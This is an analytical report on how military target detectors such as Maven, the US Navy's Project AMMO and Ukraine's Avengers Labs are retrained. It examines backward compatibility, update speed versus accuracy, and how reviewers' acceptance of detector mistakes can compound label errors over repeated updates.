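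The result depends on that penalty. If it had been small, the extra accuracy might well have outweighed the confusion. Workers in the game also saw after every round whether the AI had been right, and their scores settled again after the disruption. An operator in the field who rarely learns what was under the trees could keep trusting the wrong boxes for much longer.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the illustrative test above, compatibility is 810/850, or 95%. Bansal's team trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. Performance rose every time, but compatibility was between 40% and 76%. Few detector updates enlarge the training data 25-fold, so a fielded detector should lose a smaller share of its earlier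 correct answers.

Their remedy changes the training loss:

Loss = ordinary error + λ × error on cases the old version got right

When λ is 1, training penalizes an error on a case the old version got right twice as heavily as an error on a case it got wrong. Unlike distillation, this doesn't encourage the new version to copy the old one's mistakes. In the reported tests, a moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing for very high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably.

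Later work has tried to improve this trade-off. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* blends the weights of the old and new models to try to reduce negative flips at the same accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) gives more weight to the cases that matter to a particular user, though the benefit varied widely among users. For a detector, that might mean protecting accuracy on ships for a coastal unit and on armour for an inland one, which would require maintaining two versions.

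*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can make a model lose resistance to deliberately altered inputs. A new version might recognize every ordinary tank that the old one did but miss a disguised tank that the old one recognized. A test on ordinary images wouldn't reveal this loss.

All of these penalties also depend on correct labels. If an archive lists an inflatable decoy as a tank and the old detector agreed, the software counts that as a case the old detector got right. It then penalizes the new detector more heavily for recognizing the decoy.

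## How Maven, the US Navy and Ukraine update their detectors

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether fielded programmes take precautions like these, because officials and contractors mostly talk about how fast they update their detectors and how much data they hold. They have disclosed parts of the loop for Project Maven, the US Navy's Project AMMO and Ukraine's Avengers Labs. Nearly all the figures come from people who run these programmes or sell to them.

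### Maven's 90-day cycle

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding targets, choosing which to strike and striking them. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production. The corps timed the cycle to match the exercises so that soldiers could quickly judge the developers' latest work. Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the development exercises.

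The 90 days apply to the whole system, including its maps and the screens where commanders approve a strike. Probasco doesn't say that vendors retrained every detector each time. If they released fixes only on that schedule, and errors were found at a steady rate, an error would go unfixed for about 45 days on average, or longer if it was found too late to fix in the next release.

Soldiers could also go directly to the developers. Some told the researchers that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better, and the developers improved it across different weather conditions. This is probably the clearest public example of a working feedback loop in Maven, and it began with soldiers' observations rather than monitoring software. Probasco gives no accuracy figures from before or after the fix. It is also unclear how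 long the fix took and whether the developers added images of bad weather or just changed a threshold.

A Maven update can also replace one company's detector with another's. The defence contractor ECS Federal added and dropped algorithm vendors based on feedback from soldiers and programme staff. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Replacing a vendor is quicker than waiting for it to improve, but the new detector may have been trained on different data and fail in different cases. Operators who had learned when the old detector failed would have to learn this again for the new one.

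Probasco's main result is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of one from the Iraq War that had more than 2,000 staff. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who championed the system at the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, a reasonable measure for a commander. But the system also gave soldiers direct access to satellite images and replaced a manual process for approving strikes, so the comparison can't show how much the detectors contributed, let alone how much any one update did.

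### One night in 2022

Maven's fastest reported update came early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The detectors were not ready for snow or tanks, and Bateman and Manson discuss the rushed response. Manson says US staff gathered more satellite imagery, asked Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms, and had the algorithms retrained "overnight". The new training images showed the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

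The computing for retraining could plausibly be done overnight, since ten passes through even the illustrative archive of 500,000 images took only 14 hours. The labels are harder to explain, because somebody first had to obtain the images and mark the tanks, and Manson doesn't say how long that took or whether "overnight" includes it.

A column of tanks is also unusually easy to label, because the vehicles are close together on a known road and nobody doubts whose they are. But they are similar vehicles in one season and one landscape, so a detector trained on them could do very well on the next picture of the column and much worse on a tank parked in a village. That may have been good enough for the week in question. Testing the detector on the same column, though, would create the same leakage problem as testing it on neighbouring video frames.

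A later project went much less well, by Manson's account. The Maven team tried to adapt its algorithms to run on drones and recognize Chinese ships, but she says the algorithms were "never delivered on time". Fitting them to many types of drone was difficult, officials fought among themselves, and some drone companies preferred their own software. Developers can change a detector in one place if it runs in a data centre, but a detector on a drone has to fit the onboard computer.

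### Who labels for Maven

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven in 2022, pays contractors for labels. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year, $24 million contract for Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to label Maven data from July 2024. The agency called it a bridge contract, and two months later NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a contract with a ceiling of $708 million.

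NGA awarded Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup, on 25 September 2025, and the contract is now in its second year. It has a three-year base period and a four-year option, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The company specializes in labeling for classified systems, and its partners include BAE Systems and the satellite firm Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

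The $708 million is the most that agencies can order, and they may order much less. Spread over seven years, it comes to about $101 million a year, roughly four times the bridge contract. But Sequoia also serves other NGA programmes and other parts of the defence and intelligence establishment, so Maven's share could be much smaller.

The award came 360 days after the request for bids, as long as four of the 18th Airborne Corps' development cycles. The bridge contract would have run out about two months before the award unless NGA extended it. An army that wants to update detectors every few weeks has to have labeling contracts in place well before it needs the labels.

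Giving one company so much of the work should make the labels more consistent. But a mistake in that company's labeling instructions, such as counting a burnt-out hull as a tank, could then affect several programmes at once. NGA's award announcement gives the ceiling but not the number of labels, the price of each or the error rate the agency will accept. It is also unclear how many of the soldiers' corrections end up in the training data.

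### Project AMMO's underwater loop

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the detectors on underwater drones that hunt for mines. The drones use sonar and underwater cameras, so the results don't transfer directly to aerial or satellite imagery. AMMO is still a useful comparison because its update loop is unusually well documented.

The need for updates is also similar. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, points out in Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* that the sea floor looks different in the Red Sea than it does off Hawaii. Mines also differ between countries, and the sea floor is full of harmless objects such as fishing traps.

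DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists what the Navy needed: monitoring after deployment, efficient retrieval of data, rapid retraining, conversion to run on particular hardware, validation and redeployment. Chen (2025), a Navy captain, presented the Mk 18 underwater drone as the main example. In practice, the loop works roughly like this:

1. A drone scans the sea floor, and its detector marks objects that look like mines.
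2. Sailors retrieve the data, and monitoring software looks for signs of drift.
3. The Navy's developers retrain the detector.
4. They validate the new version and record which earlier models it came from.
5. Software shrinks or converts the model so that it can run on the drone's computer.
6. Sailors install it for the next mission.

Several companies supply the tools. Fiddler's software looks for drift in unstructured data such as images, and displays the data in clusters to help engineers find the cause. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes a similar tool that clusters data so that developers can identify new targets faster. If 40 sonar images of an unfamiliar cylinder end up in one cluster, a developer can review them together instead of finding them one by one.

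The Navy's own developers still create and refine the models, according to Domino, the company whose platform connects the tools. DIU does not explain who labels the images. In the older process that Latent AI describes, sailors reviewed the drones' images to tell fishing traps from explosives, so their decisions would be an obvious source of labels.

Those labels could be better than most labels from a land war. An object on the sea floor usually stays there, so the Navy can send a diver or a second drone to identify it, whereas a truck under trees can drive off before anyone checks. AMMO's sponsors also haven't explained whether it records the results of such checks as labels.

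### A few days, six days or two weeks

The Navy first used the new tools in an exercise in the fall of 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the tools cut the time for updating a model by 97%, from six months to a few days. Later figures come mostly from Domino Data Lab. The company's case study *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives an update time of two weeks, and its *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives six days. The Reuters story *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) attributes to the company the claim that the time fell to "days".

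| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily, on the 2023 exercise | Six months for an update | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab case study | 12 months to retrain, six to deploy | Two weeks for each |
| Stone | Up to six months for an update | Days |
| Domino, August 2026 | 12 months to retrain, six to deploy | Six days for each |

Cutting six months by 97% leaves five or six days, so "a few days" and "six days" may well be the same result. Cutting it to two weeks would be a 92% reduction. The case study may describe an earlier stage of the project or a different set of steps, but it doesn't explain the difference.

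The vendors' figures for the old process don't match either. Latent AI, another vendor, says that retraining and updating together could take up to six months. Domino gives 12 months for retraining and another six for deployment, or 18 in total if the two ran in sequence. If the steps of the new process also run in sequence, it takes 12 days, not six.

None of these accounts makes clear when the six days begin. It could be when a drone first films a new type of mine, when the labels are finished or when an engineer starts the update. Ukraine's Zvook team needs about a week just to record a new type of drone, and an unfamiliar mine could easily take longer to find and photograph. If the six days leave out collection and labeling, a ship's crew waits longer than that for a detector updated for the new mine.

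The old delay also came mostly from scheduling rather than machine learning. Domino says that the Navy had tied software updates to the drones' hardware maintenance, so a new model had to wait for the next overhaul. Even a detector retrained in an afternoon could have waited months. Separating the two schedules probably accounts for much of the improvement in deployment time, and other armed forces could do the same without buying a new training method.

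Even if all the vendors' figures are right, they measure how quickly the Navy can produce an update, not how often it does. A force that can retrain in six days may release only two new versions a year because it has few new images or because testing takes longer.

The Navy has nevertheless spent more on the project with each contract. Domino received $16.5 million in 2025, with plans to go beyond mine-hunting, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*. In late April 2026, while US forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million.

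Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to look for Iranian ones in the strait, the Navy could be ready "in a week rather than a year". His example was hypothetical, and his company sells the software. It also assumes that the Navy already has images of Iranian mines to train on. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment for the story.

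Shaun Lieb, who commanded the Navy's Task Force 75, credited AMMO with improving the Navy's ability to detect targets, Verdict reported. He may be right, but the public accounts give no recall or false alarm rate for the old or new models. These rates would be more useful to a ship's captain than the update time, because a false alarm may take up a few hours of a diver's time and a missed mine may sink the ship.

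### Ukraine's five million frames

Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian training platform, draws most of its five million annotated frames from the DELTA battle-management system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*).

Five million frames is a large dataset by military standards, but the frames are less varied than their number suggests. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in March 2026 that Ukraine had collected millions of frames on "tens of thousands of combat flights", according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). If there were 50,000 flights, each would have contributed 100 frames on average, and many of those would show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle.

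The ministry used the dataset to train its own detector, which runs in Vezha, the part of DELTA that carries live video. It processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Ukraine therefore has a single system where units watch the video, the detector marks it and the developers collect the next round of training data. It is not obvious that Maven or AMMO has an equivalent.

The ministry continuously adds new frames, choosing data with practical value in combat, and Odessa Journal reported that the ministry's Innovation Center trains the Avengers detector continuously. Neither account gives a release schedule. "Continuously" could mean that engineers release a new version every night or that they are always working on the next one, and only nightly releases would help a unit that met a new decoy yesterday. The ministry also doesn't say who draws the bounding boxes, or how many of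 the boxes started as a unit's corrections in DELTA.

### What the 70% is measured against

According to the ministry, the detector finds 70% of enemy targets. Officials have described this figure in at least three ways:

| Source | What the 70% describes |
|---|---|
| Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal, October 2025 | Accuracy in detecting "unique" units of equipment |
| The ministry on AI weapons, 2026 | Enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video streams |
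| The ministry on Avengers Labs, 2026 | All enemy targets, by day and night |

*Data-driven warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) uses the first wording, and *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, uses the second. The second is the most informative because it limits the claim to equipment that a drone filmed. A tank under a net in a barn is an enemy target, but it doesn't appear in the video, so it can't count against the detector. "All enemy targets" is almost certainly too broad. It would also include infantry, who are much smaller and harder to find than vehicles.

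If the figure is recall, somebody must have counted the equipment in the footage, including what the detector missed. The ministry hasn't published how this was done. The easiest method would be to count only the vehicles that drone crews had already reported, but this could overstate recall. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the footage, crews report 800 of them, and the detector finds 560 of those 800, for a measured recall of 70%. If it finds only 40 of the 200 that the crews overlooked, its actual recall is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

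The word "unique" probably means that a vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in. At 30 frames a second, a tank in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. A detector that marks it in only 15 of them has found the tank, though its frame-by-frame recall is 5%. That is good enough to alert an operator, but it would be a poor basis for guiding a drone in the last seconds of an attack, which is another use the ministry lists for models trained on the dataset.

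Both Shmyhal and the ministry add that detection takes 2.2 seconds. They don't say whether this is the time since a vehicle entered the picture or just the computer's processing time. If it is the time since the vehicle entered, the average must leave out vehicles the detector never found.

The 70% figure comes without a false alarm rate. One false alarm in each stream would give drone crews more than 100,000 to dismiss each month, or about 3,300 a day. An older figure, from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, counts detections of vehicles and equipment, but such a count can rise because the detector got better, because more drones were flying or because three drones filmed the same truck.

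Oddly, the ministry was still giving the 70% figure in 2026, after Shmyhal gave it in October 2025, despite many more frames and presumably several rounds of training. The detector may have stopped improving. It may also have improved but been used on harder footage, since Shmyhal said that night detection was still in preparation and the later claim covers both day and night. Or the ministry may simply have reused an old number. Scores for each version on one fixed reference test set would show whether the detector had improved.

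### Training on data that stays in Ukraine

Ukraine has begun to let other countries train on the platform. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026), and a month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. According to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026), Kyiv had shared combat data with allies before but had never given a foreign country access to the training system. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that covers access to Avengers Labs (Singsit, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, 2026).

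Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays its release to the British companies to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The companies have to work inside a secure system and can't download the dataset. According to UNITED24 Media, developers submit their training and validation code to the platform instead of handling the footage themselves.

The delay makes sense for security, but it reduces the data's value. Livingstone doesn't report how long it is. If it were 60 days, a British company training a detector today would have no pictures of a cage that Russian crews began fitting last month. The delay would hardly matter for detecting ordinary tanks and trucks.

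The ban on downloads also prevents developers from checking labels. When a detector fails on a test image, an engineer normally looks at the picture and sometimes finds that the label was wrong and the detector was right. A developer who sends in code and gets back scores can't see the picture, so Ukraine's own staff would have to find these errors. But because Ukraine controls the data, it could test every company's detector on the same hidden frames, which would make the results much easier to compare than figures that each company produces for itself.

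British drones may also carry different cameras from the Ukrainian ones that collected the footage, so the companies would still need some images of their own. They will also need a way to get corrections back from the field if Britain wants to keep improving the detectors after the first version. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, quotes a defence source who said Britain was considering the data for target identification and decision support. Reviewers' corrections could therefore come from a headquarters as well as from drones.

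### Faster updates, unknown gains

| | Maven | Project AMMO | Ukraine's detector in DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies labels | Contractors paid by NGA | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though most frames come from DELTA |
| Who retrains | Vendors | Navy developers with vendors' tools | The ministry's Innovation Center |
| Update time | 90 days for the whole system, and once "overnight" | From a few days to two weeks | "Continuously", with no schedule |
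| Accuracy before and after an update | A partial recovery in 2022, with no final figure | None published | 70% in both 2025 and 2026 |

There is fairly good evidence that update times have shortened. Domino has an obvious interest in the AMMO figures, but DIU and the Navy reported a similar reduction after an exercise, and Probasco's interviewees described a cycle that her team partly observed. The evidence that each update makes a detector more accurate is much weaker. The best is Manson's account of the 2022 recovery, but those detectors had barely worked in Ukraine at first.

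There are respectable reasons for the gap. An update time gives little away, whereas a published recall for tanks under nets would tell enemy crews whether to bother with nets. Accuracy is also harder to measure, because it takes fresh labels from the place where the detector is working. But speed is a poor substitute for it, as an illustrative case shows. Suppose enemy crews adopt a new disguise every 60 days, and each time the detector's recall drops from 80% to 40% until an update arrives:

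| Update | Average recall over the 60 days |
|---|---|
| Arrives after six months | 40% |
| Arrives after six days, recovers 5 points | 44.5% |
| Arrives after two weeks, recovers everything | 71% |
| Arrives after six days, recovers everything | 76% |

The six-month update always arrives after the disguise has changed again. Cutting the delay from six months to six days adds 36 points if the update works and less than five if it mostly doesn't. Cutting it from two weeks to six days adds only about five points. A programme that already updates every two weeks would therefore gain more from checking whether its updates work than from making them faster.

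## How accepted mistakes become training labels

An update can fail because some of its training labels are the old detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector marks an inflatable decoy as a tank with a confidence of 0.71. A reviewer with 40 more boxes to check glances at it and clicks "accept", and the software stores "tank" as the correct answer. Training treats stored answers as certain, so it pushes the model's score for that shape towards 1, and the next version might give a similar decoy 0.9. A hurried reviewer then has even less reason to question the box, and an algorithm that picks uncertain frames for annotation will probably skip the frame.

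The damage depends largely on how many wrong boxes reviewers accept. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with Maven's algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" This is good evidence that review can be very fast, but not that it lets errors through. If 80% of a detector's boxes are right, a perfect reviewer will accept three boxes in a row about half the time. It is also unclear whether the officer's clicks ever became training labels.

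### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Researchers can measure how often people accept mistakes by planting some. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues did this with microscope images of cells in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020). Checking labels on cells is similar to checking them on tanks, because both require an expert to judge marks on small shapes that are easy to confuse. Ten pathology experts first labeled images without help. Two weeks later, they corrected labels already on the images. They knew the labels were computer-generated, but not that the researchers had planted errors among them.

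In the hardest task, finding dividing cells in tumours, the researchers deleted a fifth of the true labels and added the same number of false ones, so one label in five was wrong. In two tasks that looked easier, both on samples from horses' lungs, they changed the labelled type or grade of some cells.

| Planted mistake | Corrected when the wrong label was showing | Right when no label was showing |
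|---|---|---|
| Fake dividing cell, easy to spot | 29% | 86% |
| Fake dividing cell, medium | 23% | 83% |
| Fake dividing cell, hard to spot | 16% | 74% |
| Wrong cell type | 78% | 86% |
| Wrong grade | 57% | 59% |

The experts would rarely have marked the fake cells themselves, but they left most of them in place. This may be partly inertia, since keeping a fake takes no action and adding one takes a click, but the effect on the training data is the same whatever the reason. The suggestions had much less effect on cell types, which are easy to tell apart, and almost none on grades, which the experts often got wrong anyway.

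Confusable classes matter in ordinary photographs too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to classify objects with and without a proposed class. People chose the class more often when it was proposed in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday images, and for kitchen items in COCO, another image set. The effect was weak or absent in the street scenes of KITTI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, varies by task, interface and accountability. A military detector's mistakes will often involve objects that look like something else, and reviewers are probably most inclined to accept those mistakes.

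The form of a question can lead people to accept a label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) re-examined ImageNet, whose annotators had been asked whether a given label was present in each image. When annotators were asked the same way about other labels, they often said yes to those too. For more than 70% of images, they chose some other label at least half as often as the official one. Some of these images contain several objects, so a second label isn't always a mistake. Still, asking "Is this a tank?" is a weaker test than asking "What is this?"

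*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in companies' emissions reports. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the written rules to recognize. Deciding whether a burnt-out hull counts as a tank also requires applying written rules. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors people would have made on their own.

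In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. About 7% of the time, a wrong suggestion overturned an assessment that had been right. A time limit did not make this more common, but the experts relied more on the AI when they had less time, and the errors they took from it were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

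### How many accepted labels are wrong

A formula connects these catch rates to the training data. Let f be the share of detections that are wrong and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Assume for now that reviewers accept every correct detection.

Take 1,000 detections with f at 20%, so 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If c is 40%, reviewers reject 80 of the wrong ones and accept the other 120. They have then accepted 920 boxes, of which 120, or 13%, are wrong. In general:

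Share of accepted labels that are wrong = f(1 − c) ÷ [(1 − f) + f(1 − c)] = f(1 − c) ÷ (1 − fc)

| Wrong detections (f) | c = 0 | c = 40% | c = 70% | c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 23% | 9% |

The bottom row is close to Maven's early deployment in Somalia, where more than half of the detections were wrong. Reviewers who caught 70% of the errors there would still have left nearly a quarter of the accepted labels wrong. The pathology experts reviewing dividing cells caught only about 23% of the fakes, which made up 20% of the initial labels. If they kept every true label, about 16% of the labels would have been wrong after review.

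Careless review can also make a detector look better than it is. The correction rate, the share of reviewed detections that reviewers reject or change, here equals f × c, where f is the share of reviewed detections that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. With f at 20%, the correction rate is 14% if reviewers catch 70% of the errors and 8% if they catch 40%. A commander comparing two units with the same detector might conclude that it works better in the unit with the 8% rate, even though that unit's labels are worse.

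If reviewers also rejected a tenth of the correct detections, the share of wrong labels would rise from 13% to 14%.

### When the errors die out and when they grow

The next version's errors depend on how strongly it learns from the wrong labels. Let g be the share of its detections that are wrong, divided by the share of its training labels that were wrong. If g is 1, the new version reproduces label errors at the rate at which they occur. If g is below 1, training smooths some of them out, and if it is above 1, training exaggerates them. Then:

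Next f = g × f(1 − c) ÷ (1 − fc)

Here are the shares of wrong detections over five versions, with illustrative values of g and c:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, c = 40% | 20% | 13% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| g = 2, c = 70% | 20% | 14% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| g = 2, c = 40% | 20% | 26% | 35% | 49% | 73% |

When f is small, each round multiplies it by roughly g(1 − c). Errors die out if this product is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The product is 0.6 in the first two rows and 1.2 in the third. So if the model only copies label errors, even mediocre reviewers will gradually remove them. If the model doubles them, reviewers have to catch more than half to remove them over time.

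When g is above 1, errors can also grow despite good reviewers if the first version makes enough of them. In the second row, the error rate falls from 20%, but it would rise if more than 57% of the first version's detections were wrong. Reviewers remove errors by rejecting boxes, but when most boxes are wrong, too few correct ones remain to outweigh the wrong ones they accept.

The model is much simpler than a real programme. It trains each version only on the last round of accepted boxes and leaves out errors with other causes, such as blur, which would keep f above zero. Correct old labels help a great deal. If new labels make up a fifth of the training data and all the old ones are correct, a 13% error rate among the new labels becomes less than 3% overall. But old labels can't help with a decoy that first appeared last month. The value of c is also unlikely to stay fixed, since reviewers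 may challenge fewer boxes as the detector's confidence rises. Nobody has published g for a military detector.

### Models that learn from their own labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a harsher version of this cycle, in which nobody checks the model's labels. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k others. The researchers add both to the existing data and train a new model from scratch. They then measure a bias, such as how often the model predicts "dog".

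Suppose that each model's answers differ from its training data by at most δ on this measure, and that δ doesn't grow as data accumulate. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total bias then never exceeds:

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

The limit on the bias is 2δ if people supply half of the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth. The bias therefore need not grow without limit over repeated rounds, as long as people keep adding labels and the model reproduces its training data faithfully.

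A model that always gives the most likely label can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. In one example, a set of pictures shows nurses and doctors who look identical, and two-thirds of the pictures are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer will call every one of them a nurse. A model that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time will get many individual pictures wrong but will preserve the dataset's balance. Detectors normally report the most likely class, so if two-thirds of the labels for an ambiguous outline are "tank", a detector may mark nearly all such outlines as tanks.

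Taori and Hashimoto's experiments included a stable case and an unstable one. In the stable case, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the model's share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. The unstable case used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labeled female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, about 20 points too often, so δ was already large. After 16 rounds, the figure had risen to 97% with 80% model labels, and to 95% even when humans labeled half of the new data.

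The dog classifier also became more accurate as its bias grew, because it had more data, so its average accuracy gave no warning.

These results are not a forecast for a military loop. The models classified whole images or the people in them rather than searching for small objects, the mix of images never changed, and the human labels were independent of the model. Accepted boxes fall between the two kinds of label in the experiment, because a person has looked at them but may have deferred to the detector. Counting every accepted box as a human label would make the formula far too optimistic.

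### Hospital models that changed their own labels

Hospitals have a related problem, because doctors may act on a model's prediction before anyone knows whether it was right. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays and a model that predicted which patients would die. In the simulation, a wrong prediction of death could lead doctors to give palliative care instead of treatment. The patient would then die, and the record would show the prediction as correct.

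When the simulated doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate (the share of would-be survivors it marked as dying) kept rising as engineers retrained it. A model updated every year did better than one left unchanged since 1997 when the labels were clean, but worse when they were corrupted. The decline was slower when doctors trusted the model less. In one test, the false positive rate climbed while AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed steady. The model still ranked patients in much the same order but marked more of them as dying.

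A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of halving the number of false positives that became labels. Later versions of the model degraded less when a random half of the false positives were corrected than when the threshold was raised until the model produced half as many. Raising the threshold removes only the model's least confident errors, while random correction also removes some of the confident ones. This is encouraging for programmes whose reviewers catch only some mistakes, provided those mistakes aren't all easy to spot.

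The follow-up also found that updating more often made the decline worse when engineers trained only on a sliding window of recent data, but not when they kept all the old data. Keeping old images therefore protects a model from its own recent errors as well as from forgetting.

Both studies are deliberately pessimistic, and their worst results assume that every wrong prediction becomes a label. They also used tables of patient measurements, not images. Most importantly, a wrong prediction in the simulation changed what happened to the patient, whereas labeling a decoy as a tank doesn't change the decoy, so a second sensor or a later photograph can still show that the label was wrong. In both settings, though, the wrong labels agree with the model, so testing it on those labels will give it a good score.

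Evidence from a working hospital system suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and used the findings to simulate retraining. AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, though the losses added up over time. The cause was also nearly the reverse of the one above, because a correct alert can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration, which makes the alert look false in the record. The small change is reassuring for hospitals like this one, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who accept decoys.

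### Random errors and repeated ones

Most wrong labels probably do little damage, and reviewed suggestions are often better than labels people make alone. The pathology experts accepted most of the fakes, but a classifier trained on one expert's corrected labels was still 90% accurate on average, compared with 84% for one trained on an expert's unaided labels. The corrected labels also took less time. For dividing cells, they took 111 seconds per image instead of 338.

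That comparison favours the suggestions. The researchers deliberately kept most of the on-screen labels correct, and they added fake labels and deleted real ones in equal numbers. Marzahl and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may have kept the classifier from learning a bias. A real detector may make far more errors of one kind than the other.

In a 2026 trial reported in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people reviewed a real detector's boxes on driving images. The researchers compared the results with labels they had carefully redrawn. The average overlap was 84.7% for the dataset's original labels, 86.9% for the detector's boxes and 88.3% for those boxes after ordinary review. The detector's boxes fit better than the original labels even before review, a reminder that the alternative to a reviewed label is seldom perfect.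 These figures measure how well the boxes fit, not whether reviewers noticed a wrong class.

Training can tolerate many errors if they are random. In the earlier example, 120 of the 920 accepted boxes were wrong. If those errors were spread across all types of vehicle, terrain and lighting, correct labels would far outnumber wrong ones for each kind of image. The model would learn mostly the right answers, perhaps with lower confidence.

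If all 200 wrong detections were the same type of inflatable tank, the accepted labels would still be only 13% wrong, but all 120 errors would train the model to call that decoy a tank. If engineers also trained on the 80 decoys that reviewers rejected, 60% of the labels for that decoy would be "tank". If they trained only on accepted boxes, 100% would be. No opposite errors would offset these, because nobody has been labeling real tanks as decoys. The rejected boxes, which reviewers judged correctly, are therefore essential training data.

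Repeated errors are also harder for software to find. In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues tested three methods of spotting mislabeled examples. On income data, all three found random errors better than chance but had more trouble with errors the model had caused. On credit data, none found the model-caused errors better than chance. One method looked for labels in which the model had low confidence, so it is little use when the model is confidently wrong.

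### Labeling before seeing the detector's answer

The most direct remedy is blind labeling, in which a reviewer labels the image before seeing any boxes. The strongest evidence for it comes from the microscope experiment, where unaided experts avoided 74–86% of the fake cells, while experts who saw the fakes removed only 16–29%. If analysts looking at decoys behaved the same way, blind labels would keep most of these errors out of the training data.

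Doing this for every frame would be slow, and people working alone make other mistakes, such as missing targets that a detector would have found. Doing it for a sample is more practical. At the speeds in the microscope study, labeling one image in ten blind would raise the average time by about a fifth, from 111 to 134 seconds. Adam and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hospitals, in which doctors would record their opinion just before and just after seeing the prediction for a random fraction of patients, and engineers would leave out cases where the prediction seemed unreliable.

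An armed force could copy the design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice that was sometimes wrong, and then answered again. A unit that stored a reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the detector's output would have an independent label and a record of how often the output changed the reviewer's mind. The reviewer could still use the detector's help in the second answer.

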